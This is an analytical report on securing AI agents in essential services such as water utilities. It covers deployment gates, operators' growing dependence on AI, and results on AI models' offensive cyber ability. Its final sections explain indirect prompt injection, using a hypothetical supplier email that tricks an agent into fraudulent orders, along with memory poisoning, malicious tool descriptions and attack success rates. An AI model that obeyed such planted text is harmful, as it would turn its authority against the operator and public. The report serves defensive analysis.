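# Security of AI Agents in Critical Infrastructure: Dependence, Trust and Deployment Gates

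## AI agents, critical infrastructure and deployment gates: the basic terms

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human involvement at each step. Critical infrastructure means services whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy, such as electricity, drinking water, hospitals and payments. Agents increasingly work inside these services, and someone has to decide whether an agent is fit to access anything important before granting that access. A deployment gate is the point at which someone makes this decision, and it requires stated evidence before anyone releases the system, connects it or gives it more authority.

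This report takes its terms from AI research, computer security and control engineering, and uses some of them in a different sense. The operator is the organisation that runs an infrastructure service and decides how to use AI in it, whereas an engineer in a pumping station would use the word for the person at the console. The developer is the company that trains an AI model and decides who may use it. Often a vendor builds an agent around the developer's model and sells it to the operator.

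### The parts of an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 with the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the other components as tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A tool is any software the model can call on, such as a search function, an email account or a booking system. External data sources are what the model can read. Memory carries notes from one step or day to the next, and the planning workflow breaks a goal into steps. The agent also needs permissions, which set what it may do with each tool and data source.

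A maintenance planner at a hypothetical water company types "schedule repairs for this pump". The software around the model first assembles a block of text called the context. It contains the company's standing instructions, the planner's request, a list of available tools and any useful notes from memory, such as that the night crew does not work at this site. The model uses the context to produce a plan: look up the fault history, check the stock of spare parts, find a day when the station can run without the pump, and book a crew.

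The model cannot open a database itself, so it writes a structured request, such as one for twelve months of vibration readings from the pump. Ordinary software checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs it and adds the result to the model's context. The model then continues from the longer text. If the readings point to a worn bearing and the stock system shows no replacement on the shelf, the model adds a purchase order to the plan. The loop continues until the crew has a date and the planner has a reply.

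Agents differ from earlier language-model systems partly in that they can pursue objectives the user has left underspecified, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The purchase order is a small example, since the planner never mentioned buying anything. The model has only written a request, so whether the order goes through depends on the permission check. Everything the agent reads, including a supplier's web page or a contractor's remark in the fault log, enters the same context as the company's instructions.

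Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which long predates AI agents, defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, so reading a file and writing to it require separate permissions. It calls the entity that holds permissions a principal and treats it as the unit of accountability. If an agent uses the planner's login, it becomes harder to tell who is accountable, because the log will record the agent's purchase of a bearing as the planner's. The five countries' agencies recommend that each agent be a separate principal with its own cryptographic keys.

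An agent can also start without a human prompt if its designer sets a trigger, such as a vibration reading above a certain limit. Some agents can create other agents to handle parts of a job.

### AI-assisted systems

In an AI-assisted system, AI advises people or writes code for them, and a person or ordinary software carries out the result. If the water company used such a system instead, a model would read the same vibration history and draft a recommendation to replace the bearing within three weeks. The planner would read it and decide whether to book the crew. Bad advice still does damage if the planner trusts it, but the planner has a chance to reject it first.

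Code is the other form of assistance. An engineer might ask a model to write a script that books pump inspections every quarter. Once installed, the script runs without a model. The company can check it for mistakes as it would any other software, though it may miss some.

A change of settings can turn an AI-assisted product into an agent. If the drafting tool is given write access to the work-order system and the confirmation button is removed, it becomes an agent, even though the model is the same. If the button stays but a planner presses it two hundred times a day, the system is still nominally AI-assisted, but it involves less human judgement than that label implies.

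### Critical infrastructure, IT and OT

The *critical infrastructure* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) quotes American law, which defines the term as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Definitions elsewhere are similar. Fraunhofer's collection *Critical Infrastructure* includes one from the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, which adds the environment.

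Under all of these definitions, infrastructure is critical because of what happens when it fails, so a payments database can qualify as readily as a dam. The United States designates sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, according to *Critical Infrastructure*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE. These sectors depend on one another. Private companies own and operate most of the assets, according to *Lesson 1 Overview*, part of a course from the US emergency management agency, FEMA. Governments and foreign firms hold the rest. The operator deciding whether to use an AI agent is therefore usually a business.

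Each of these services uses two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles data, such as email, billing and patient records. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes, such as the controller that switches a pump or the system that runs a building's ventilation. According to NIST, all critical infrastructures use OT.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) compares IT with OT. IT departments put the confidentiality and integrity of data first, install security updates promptly and can usually restart a faulty machine. In OT, human safety comes first and the continuity of the process next. A restart may be unacceptable, and staff may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the user have to test a software change thoroughly before it is installed. IT components last three to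 five years and OT components typically 10 to 15. Some OT systems last more than 20 years, by which time the vendor may have stopped issuing fixes. AI models change every few months, so they fit IT much better than OT.

OT used to run in isolation on specialised equipment. It now uses much of the same networking and many of the same operating systems as IT, and is often connected to the business network, so it is more exposed.

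Engineers describe the arrangement with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the physical equipment at level 0 up to the business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, matches established and potential uses of AI to these levels. The table gives one use for each level, with 4 and 5 combined as in the original.

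| Purdue level | What sits there | One use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators that touch the physical process | Supplying the readings that train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Devices that regulate one process automatically | A small pre-trained model in the controller detects anomalies on the spot |
| 2: local supervision | Screens and supervisory software for one process or line | A model picks up early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
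| 3: site-wide supervision | Monitoring across a site, and the historian, a database of past readings | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | The IT systems that manage business and corporate processes | Agents and language models improve workflows between the business and engineering sides |

The AI at levels 0 to 3 is mostly predictive machine learning, trained on sensor data to do one narrow task. Language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant, and CISA and its partners advise against using them for safety decisions in OT. The water company's agent fits this pattern. Work orders and stock records are on the business network, and the vibration history can be copied from the level 3 historian. The agent doesn't need access to the level 1 controller, which starts and stops the pump, to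 schedule a repair.

### Five terms from security and safety engineering

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content a model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve the application. This can work because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

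A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone induces to use its authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy gave the name to a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler was allowed to write files in its own directory, where the company's billing records were also kept. When a user gave the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output, the compiler destroyed the records.

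Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. NIST's *least privilege* entry extends the rule to "processes acting on behalf of users". Under this rule, the pump agent could read one station's fault history and write work orders, but could not see the payroll.

Functional safety is the protection of people and property from physical harm caused by a failing control system. Its best-known equipment is the safety instrumented system, which NIST describes as a set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings a process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. The system is often independent of the ordinary controls so that their failure does not disable it.

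In red teaming, authorised people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend combining red teaming of agents with trials in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before the agents go into production.

### What makes a decision a gate

A deployment gate specifies who decides, on what evidence, what is withheld until then, and what would reverse the decision. A review that leaves any of these undefined is weaker than it looks. If nothing is withheld, the system is already running during the review. If nobody named the required evidence beforehand, reviewers can accept almost any result as sufficient.

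For the pump agent, to use invented figures, the head of maintenance might decide when to grant write access to the purchasing system. The decision would be based on a red-team report and three months in which the agent only drafted work orders and the planner had to correct fewer than one in fifty. Until then, the agent would have no write access. It would go back to drafting if it placed two wrong orders in a month or if its underlying model changed.

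When a person approves an agent's action, such as a purchase order, the approval covers only that action, whereas a deployment gate changes what the agent may do from then on without asking. An operator can use both. A series of gates that widens the agent's access in stages is known in the literature as progressive deployment.

Published examples tend to be less complete. CISA and its partners include a fictional assessment in which an operator considers using AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The operator requires in advance that moving the data take no more than 80% of network bandwidth and that false alarms be rare. The measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. These criteria answer the question about evidence well, though "rare" has no number attached, and the operator can measure a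 fall in downtime only after the system has run for some time, so a trial has to come before the full decision. The example lists the people affected but doesn't name who signs. It also has no condition for reversal, although the agencies tell operators elsewhere in the document to set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems.

Three kinds of gatekeeper can restrict the deployment of an AI agent. The operator decides which network the agent joins, which permissions it gets and whether it may act without human involvement. The developer can withhold the model, or some of its abilities, from the public or from particular customers. Governments can make release or use illegal until a condition is met, and can set terms for what their own departments buy.

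Developers and operators also know different things. A developer may test a model for months without knowing that a water company will connect it to a purchasing system. The water company knows its pumps well but has little means of examining how the developer trained the model. Government advice can help with this, but advice alone can't stop a deployment. CISA and its partners state that all action under their document is voluntary, so the generator assessment becomes a gate only if the operator refuses to connect the system until it passes.

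## Why security has become a condition for using AI in essential services

An operator has reason not to deploy an AI agent when the harm it might do, or let an attacker do, outweighs the work it saves. Two developments have made this more likely. Services increasingly rely on AI in ways that are hard to undo, so a failure of the AI can become a failure of the service. Attackers can also use AI to work faster and more cheaply.

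### How a service comes to depend on AI

Essential services come to depend on AI most visibly when they use it in daily operations. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents proposed or built for power systems, autonomous vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. Some support staff, while others take over part of the process. Errors can accumulate as an agent repeats its loop, and some of its actions can't be reversed. In a power grid, a failure can cause cascading outages. Al-Refai and colleagues find that the design of agents has advanced faster than knowledge of their reliability in these settings.

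At the hypothetical water company, dependence could build up through ordinary decisions. The agent schedules repairs for one pumping station, then for forty. The company stops updating its planners' old spreadsheet and doesn't replace two planners who retire. If the agent then stops, the pumps keep running, but repairs pile up, and within weeks some stations have no working spare pump.

The share of firms that "use AI" is a poor measure of dependence because it counts a utility whose press office drafts letters with a chatbot the same as one that can't make repairs without an AI agent. It would be more useful to ask firms how long they could keep the service running with the model switched off.

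A company can keep depending on AI-written software after it stops using the model that wrote it. For example, an AI-written script that books pump inspections will keep running after the company cancels its AI subscription, but the company will need someone who understands code that no employee wrote. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) warns that AI-generated code can speed up the release of vulnerable software at scale. An operator can receive AI-generated code from its suppliers even if it never chose to use AI.

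Many operators also rely on the same few model providers. Gekker and colleagues describe AI development as concentrated in a few private laboratories. A water company, a hospital and a bank may buy agents from three vendors without knowing that all three vendors send their requests to the same model.

An operator can lose access to a model that runs on the provider's computers, either through a technical fault or because the provider cuts it off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats control over access as a safety measure because it lets a developer ban abusers and withdraw a dangerous model. The same control lets the developer halt the water company's scheduling. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove that risk because the provider can't change or retire a copy that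 the operator holds. But the operator then has to host the model itself and loses the developer's monitoring for misuse.

People lose skills they stop practising. A planner who hasn't built a repair schedule by hand for three years will be slow at it when the agent fails, and one who joined after the agent was introduced may never have done it. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises organisations to make sure they can isolate compromised systems while maintaining critical services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. When the compromised system is the agent, an operator can follow that advice only if its staff can still do the agent's job.

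### How attackers' means have changed

AISI uses two kinds of test to measure what AI models can do in a cyberattack. In the simpler kind, a model must find and exploit one weakness in a self-contained system. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

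That length has grown quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated its doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by 2.8 in a year, and doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by almost six. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The size of the gap is uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tasks were too easy to measure its limit.

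The harder kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must chain many steps, as a real intruder would. AISI has reported on three ranges in 2026.

| Range | What it simulates | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert | April: Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts. May: a newer version of it, 6 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
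| Cooling Tower | An undefended network with a focus on operational technology | April: Mythos Preview, none. May: the newer version, 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted route for an attacker | December: GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

Zero Energy is the most informative of the three. In its earlier ranges, AISI arranged weaknesses into a path that led to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this range had no planted path, so a model had to find one that the designers didn't know about. The network belongs to a fictional research company and has separate zones for corporate work, administration and research. Its defenses include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on each machine, according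 to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research zone. To do so, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The five-hour run was the fastest and cost about $50. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At these prices, an attacker could afford to try the same attack on hundreds of organisations.

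AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with attacks, so a member of the public couldn't simply repeat the test. However, safeguards on a closed model only delay misuse, because anyone can download an open-weight model with similar abilities and strip its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that began with Mythos Preview. If they do, utilities will have had only a few months' warning, although they plan their equipment decades ahead.

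Sceptics have argued that Anthropic exaggerated the abilities of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays one of their points, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a good reason not to treat Mythos as unique, but it gives operators little reassurance because it means that two companies had reached this level by the spring.

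Attacks outside the laboratory have also changed, though less dramatically. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers connect a model to ordinary hacking software, and the model plans steps, reads the results and adapts. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited old weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lack. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

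The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions, announced disruption to some online services on 27 November and later confirmed a cyberattack. Payments continued. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but investigators have not published a forensic finding. The Canadian government and the European Commission have also recently been targets of AI-assisted attacks, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

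AI-assisted attacks add to an already heavy load of cyberattacks. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks of all kinds, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. It had to help with 337 of them and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. The NCSC forecasts that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

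### Hours to attack, weeks to repair

Haigh wants organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". An office can come close to that by letting its laptops update overnight. Fixes to operational technology take much longer, because they may have to wait days or weeks for an outage. That wait is many times longer than the median Zero Energy run. The comparison is loose, because a range run involves taking over a whole network rather than exploiting one newly published flaw, but the gap is large enough to allow for some error.

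Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, writes in the trade magazine POWER that AI can discover and exploit a vulnerability within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an incident. He offers no data for either figure, and his employer sells security to these companies. More usefully, he expects suppliers to secure the current versions of their products and abandon older ones, which would leave operators with a lot of unsupported software just as new patches come out faster.

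An operator that can't patch a machine can still make it harder to attack. Simonovich recommends using firewalls, dividing the network into segments and allowing only approved programs to run. Haigh goes further, telling organisations to take systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them effectively. A pump controller may work well without an outside connection, but a scheduling agent that uses the pump's readings would then have to get them another way or run without them.

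### What a simulated range leaves open

Unlike a defended network, Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts or remove an intruder. AISI also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and gave the model a single narrow goal. A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside, so AISI in effect tested what a model can do after an intruder has a foothold. The next version of the simulation will test both starting positions, outside the network and inside it, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

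Other differences make the range harder to attack than real networks. Zero Energy was small and new, with no forgotten servers and no employees to deceive. Haigh suggested it may be more secure than many working networks. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve them.

The security-testing company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened one. It scored 100% on individual challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for evasion, or avoiding detection, was barely higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, at 52% compared with 51%.

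That is an argument for monitoring. Haigh said that the Zero Energy result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Many small utilities have no such team, so the range is a fair warning to them.

Operational technology remains the least tested area. When Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April, it got stuck in the IT part of the range, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded three times, which shows that a model can get through an undefended range of this kind, but not that it could defeat a plant's independent safety system.

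### When an agent is a bad bet

Security can decide whether an agent is worth having. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent saves a utility $2m a year, but connecting it adds a 3% yearly chance of an incident that costs $100m. The expected loss from incidents is $3m a year, so the utility would be $1m a year worse off on average.

Now suppose that the utility spends $0.5m a year on controls, such as narrower permissions and someone to watch the logs, and that these cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected loss falls to $0.5m:

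$$2.0 - 0.5 - (0.005 \times 100) = 1.0$$

The same agent now yields a net gain of $1m a year. Security is a condition of use in this example, in the sense that the project fails without it.

The result depends heavily on the yearly probability of an incident, which nobody knows well. Without controls, the agent breaks even at 2%. A utility that estimates 1% will connect it and expect to gain $1m a year. If cheaper attacks then push the true figure to 3%, the project can be expected to lose money, although nothing at the utility has changed. Engadget reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and a calculation like this one would need redoing for the same reason.

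A bet that pays off on average over a century can still ruin a utility. One with $60m in reserves can't survive a $100m loss, so it should demand a wider margin than the calculation gives.

### Why operators spend too little

The utility may not bear the whole $100m. If contaminated water closes schools and puts many people in hospital, much of the cost falls on people who had no say in the decision. Suppose the utility would pay $10m and the public $90m. The table repeats the calculation from each point of view, in millions of dollars a year.

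| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Net result for the utility | +1.70 | +1.45 |
| Expected loss for the public | −2.70 | −0.45 |
| Net result for everyone | −1.00 | +1.00 |

Without the controls, the utility is $0.25m better off but everyone together is $2m worse off. Even careful managers could therefore decide against the controls. With these figures, the controls cover their cost to the utility only if it bears at least a fifth of the loss. Liability, fines and licence conditions can all raise its share, or a government can require the controls outright.

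The NCSC warns in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses. Gekker and colleagues make a similar economic argument about AI developers, which face hostile states with more resources than any one company. They call for public investment in security measures that a company can't justify commercially.

A shared provider adds a risk that no single operator sees. Take 50 utilities, each with the controls above and a 0.5% yearly chance of an incident. If the incidents are independent, the chance that two or more utilities have one in the same year is about 2.6%, and the chance that all 50 do is practically zero. If every incident instead comes from a fault in one model that they all use, there is a 0.5% chance each year that all 50 fail together, at a total cost of $5bn.

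The average loss is the same in both cases, and so is each utility's own calculation. But the joint failure would be worse than 50 separate ones, because a utility in trouble normally borrows crews and equipment from its neighbours, and they would be in trouble too. The 50 utilities could reduce this risk by keeping a second model ready, but only if it came from a different provider and staff had tested the agent with it. Each utility would pay for its own backup, while much of the benefit would go to the others.

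### Should AI itself count as critical infrastructure?

One proposed response is to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, which the United States has not done. Travis Rosiek, public-sector technology chief at the data-security company Rubrik, argues in SC Media that the country should do so before a catastrophic attack forces it to. He cites the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which holds that AI already has the hallmarks of critical infrastructure because a few foundation models dominate the sector and because AI and existing critical sectors depend on each other.

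Rosiek wants designation to unlock resources and set shared expectations, above all for how quickly an organisation can restore trusted systems after an attack. He doesn't want it to become what he calls a "regulatory hammer". He ranks recovery above prevention, but Rubrik has a commercial interest in that ranking because recovery is its business. He accepts that each organisation would remain responsible for security.

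Whether the loss of AI would be debilitating, as the American definition requires, depends on how easily users could replace it. Losing one provider would be a nuisance if hospitals and utilities could switch to another model within an hour, but it might well be debilitating if they had rebuilt their work around that provider's model and lost the skills they used before. Labelling all AI as critical would also cover many systems that nobody needs in an emergency, such as a press office's chatbot.

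A government could act on the concentration without the designation. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted gave their highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets, and their top ten priorities also include joint public and private investment in AI security. Water or electricity regulators could also ask the operators they already supervise which models those operators rely on. Designation might speed up such measures, but Rosiek doesn't show that they require it.

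### Defence, delay and firms that don't wait

The most hopeful argument against making security a condition is that AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, and they often get access to the best closed models before comparable open ones exist. But defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Simonovich expects developers' time and the cost of running AI to limit how many flaws companies can fix, and in a plant each fix then has to wait for an outage.

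AI could also respond to attacks in progress. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent defends a simulated network of 37 machines for two hours, about as long as an automated attacker needs to reach its goals unopposed. The agent has to limit the combined operating cost of the attack and the defence. The defence is included because an agent that disconnects every suspicious machine can halt a hospital's work as effectively as an intruder can. A defending agent needs broad authority to be useful, so it also has to pass a deployment gate.

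Delay has drawbacks too. In the worked example, the agent would lose $0.5m over six months without the controls, so waiting for them saves money. Had the agent been worth $4m a year, it would have gained $0.5m over the same period without controls, and waiting would have lost that gain. Some agents also prevent harm, for instance by spotting a failing pump early. Security is therefore a condition only where the likely harm outweighs the benefit. This will often be true in essential services, where losses are large and fall on the public. While engineers build the controls, an operator can still get some of the benefit by letting the agent draft work orders.

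Many organisations adopt AI before they are ready to secure it. Gekker and colleagues conclude that the gap between adoption and readiness continues to widen. This is an informed judgement based on input from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, rather than a measurement. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security testing, although the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. If Gekker and colleagues are right, many adopters have yet to accept security as a condition for using AI, and an adopter that bears only a tenth of the loss has little reason to accept it.

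Securing an agent later is possible, but it becomes harder as dependence grows. In the agent's first week, the water company can switch it off and lose a few days' convenience. Two years later, the old spreadsheet is out of date and the planners who understood it have left. If the company then discovers a serious flaw, it may keep the agent running because it has no other way to schedule repairs.

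## How hostile content takes control of an agent

A prompt injection is indirect when the attacker leaves text where the agent will find it instead of interacting with the agent, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its safety rules.

### From a supplier's email to a purchase order

Suppose the water company's scheduling agent also reads email from suppliers and may place orders up to a set value. An attacker emails the maintenance department a quotation for pump bearings that includes a passage addressed to any AI that processes it, perhaps in white type on a white page. A virus scanner finds nothing wrong because the email contains only text.

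A week later, a planner asks the agent to find a replacement bearing. The agent's software searches the mailbox and adds the quotation to the model's context, below the company's standing instructions and the planner's request. The model now has one long text to continue, and the attacker wrote part of it. If the attack works, the model writes a tool request that serves the attacker, such as an order for forty bearings from a firm that doesn't exist.

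The agent is authorized to place orders of this size, so the order passes the permission check and the agent becomes the attacker's confused deputy. The possible damage depends on what else the agent can access.

The planner may not notice the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which most attacks counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of them. In one scenario, the attack has to make an email-sorting assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A list of the agent's tool calls would reveal this, but such lists are long and few users study them.

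Attacks of this kind have worked on commercial products. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't work here

Websites once had a problem that looks much the same. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. A badly written website inserts a visitor's text directly into a command, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it.

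Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program first sends the database a command with a blank in it, then separately sends the visitor's entry to fill the blank. The database compares that entry with the names it holds and never runs it as a command, whatever it contains. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

The fix depends on the database handling commands and values differently. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token, or short piece of text, from the ones before. Developers can put markers around outside content to label it as data, and train the model to ignore orders inside them. But the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey those orders. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable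 deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly.

Injection is also hard to prevent because an agent has to act on some of what it reads. If a supplier writes that a bearing will take six weeks to arrive, the agent should reschedule the repair. If the supplier writes that all orders must now go to a new address, the message could be routine or fraudulent, and the agent can't tell which from the text alone. A model that ignored everything in its documents would be safe from injection but couldn't schedule a repair.

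### Poisoned memory and misleading tool descriptions

An ordinary injection lasts as long as the hostile text stays in the context, but it can last much longer if the agent can write to a memory. The quotation might lead the agent to save a note that a certain firm is the company's preferred supplier. A month later, with the email gone, the agent would load the note as its own record of how the company works. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists writable memory as the precondition for this attack and includes hijacked goals and back doors among its effects.

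The same survey describes attacks on the document collections that agents search, where a few planted documents can steer the answers. An operator can limit both problems by recording where each note or document came from and letting notes expire. The operator could also stop an agent from saving anything while untrusted text is in its context, but the agent would then learn less.

Hostile instructions can also reach an agent through the descriptions of its tools. A model chooses among its tools by reading a short description of each, written by the tool's author. A dishonest author could write that the model must call his tool before any other, or must pass it the contents of the last email. The description enters the context before the agent reads any documents, and it may look like part of the product. Dehghantanha gives the related example of a calculator plugin that stays inactive until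 certain words appear, then acts with the agent's privileges. A tool's description can also change after a company approves it, so the company should fix the version and review each update.

### How often attacks succeed

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, hid a fixed message in a tool's reply and checked whether the agent followed it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that these fixed messages no longer worked on new frontier models by mid-2025. But a real attacker who fails can reword the message and try again. In the autumn of 2025, researchers used AI to do this rewording, and raised the success rate against twelve well-known defences from almost zero to over 90%.

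Dziemian and colleagues describe a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Every model failed some of the time. Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Unlike an outsider writing to a water company, the contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

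Models have since improved. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker from sixteen AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and copy each other's best results. It gets up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. In each one, it tries to make the target model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading when the user wanted to book a tutor.

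The same models look far more secure when tested with fixed messages. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests eleven open-weight models with one fixed message written to look as if it came from the user. On its version of AgentDojo, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the message in at most 0.1% of 949 trials each. The swarm succeeded against all three in 99% of scenarios. Part of the gap arises because the swarm's result counts scenarios instead of single attempts, and models may also be more likely to take a harmless action than to send someone's security code to a stranger. An operator that saw only the fixed-message result would still badly underestimate how vulnerable these models are.

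Two press reports add figures from Gray Swan's own benchmarks: The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (2025) and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Reported by | Attacker | Model | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | People in a public contest | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 0.5% |
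| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 8.5% |
| The Decoder | "Very strong" attacks from Gray Swan | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Schneier on Security | Gray Swan's later benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |
| Reflection AI | One fixed message | Kimi K3 | 1 | 0.0% |
| | | Inkling 1T | 1 | 43.4% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Swarm of AI agents running on Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon | 150 / 320 | 13% / 34% |
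| | | Kimi K3 | 150 / 320 | 95% / 99% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.5% in the contest and 4.7% on the benchmark. The contest figure includes beginners' first attempts, while the benchmark uses attacks that Gray Swan considers very strong. Kurakin and colleagues find the same effect with AI attackers. When weaker Gemini models ran the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 attempts. The 13% rate appeared only when Argon attacked itself. A success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and it can rise when a better attacker comes out, even if the operator changes nothing.

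The scoring method also matters, though less. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), an AI judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while automatic checks counted 15.4%.

### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

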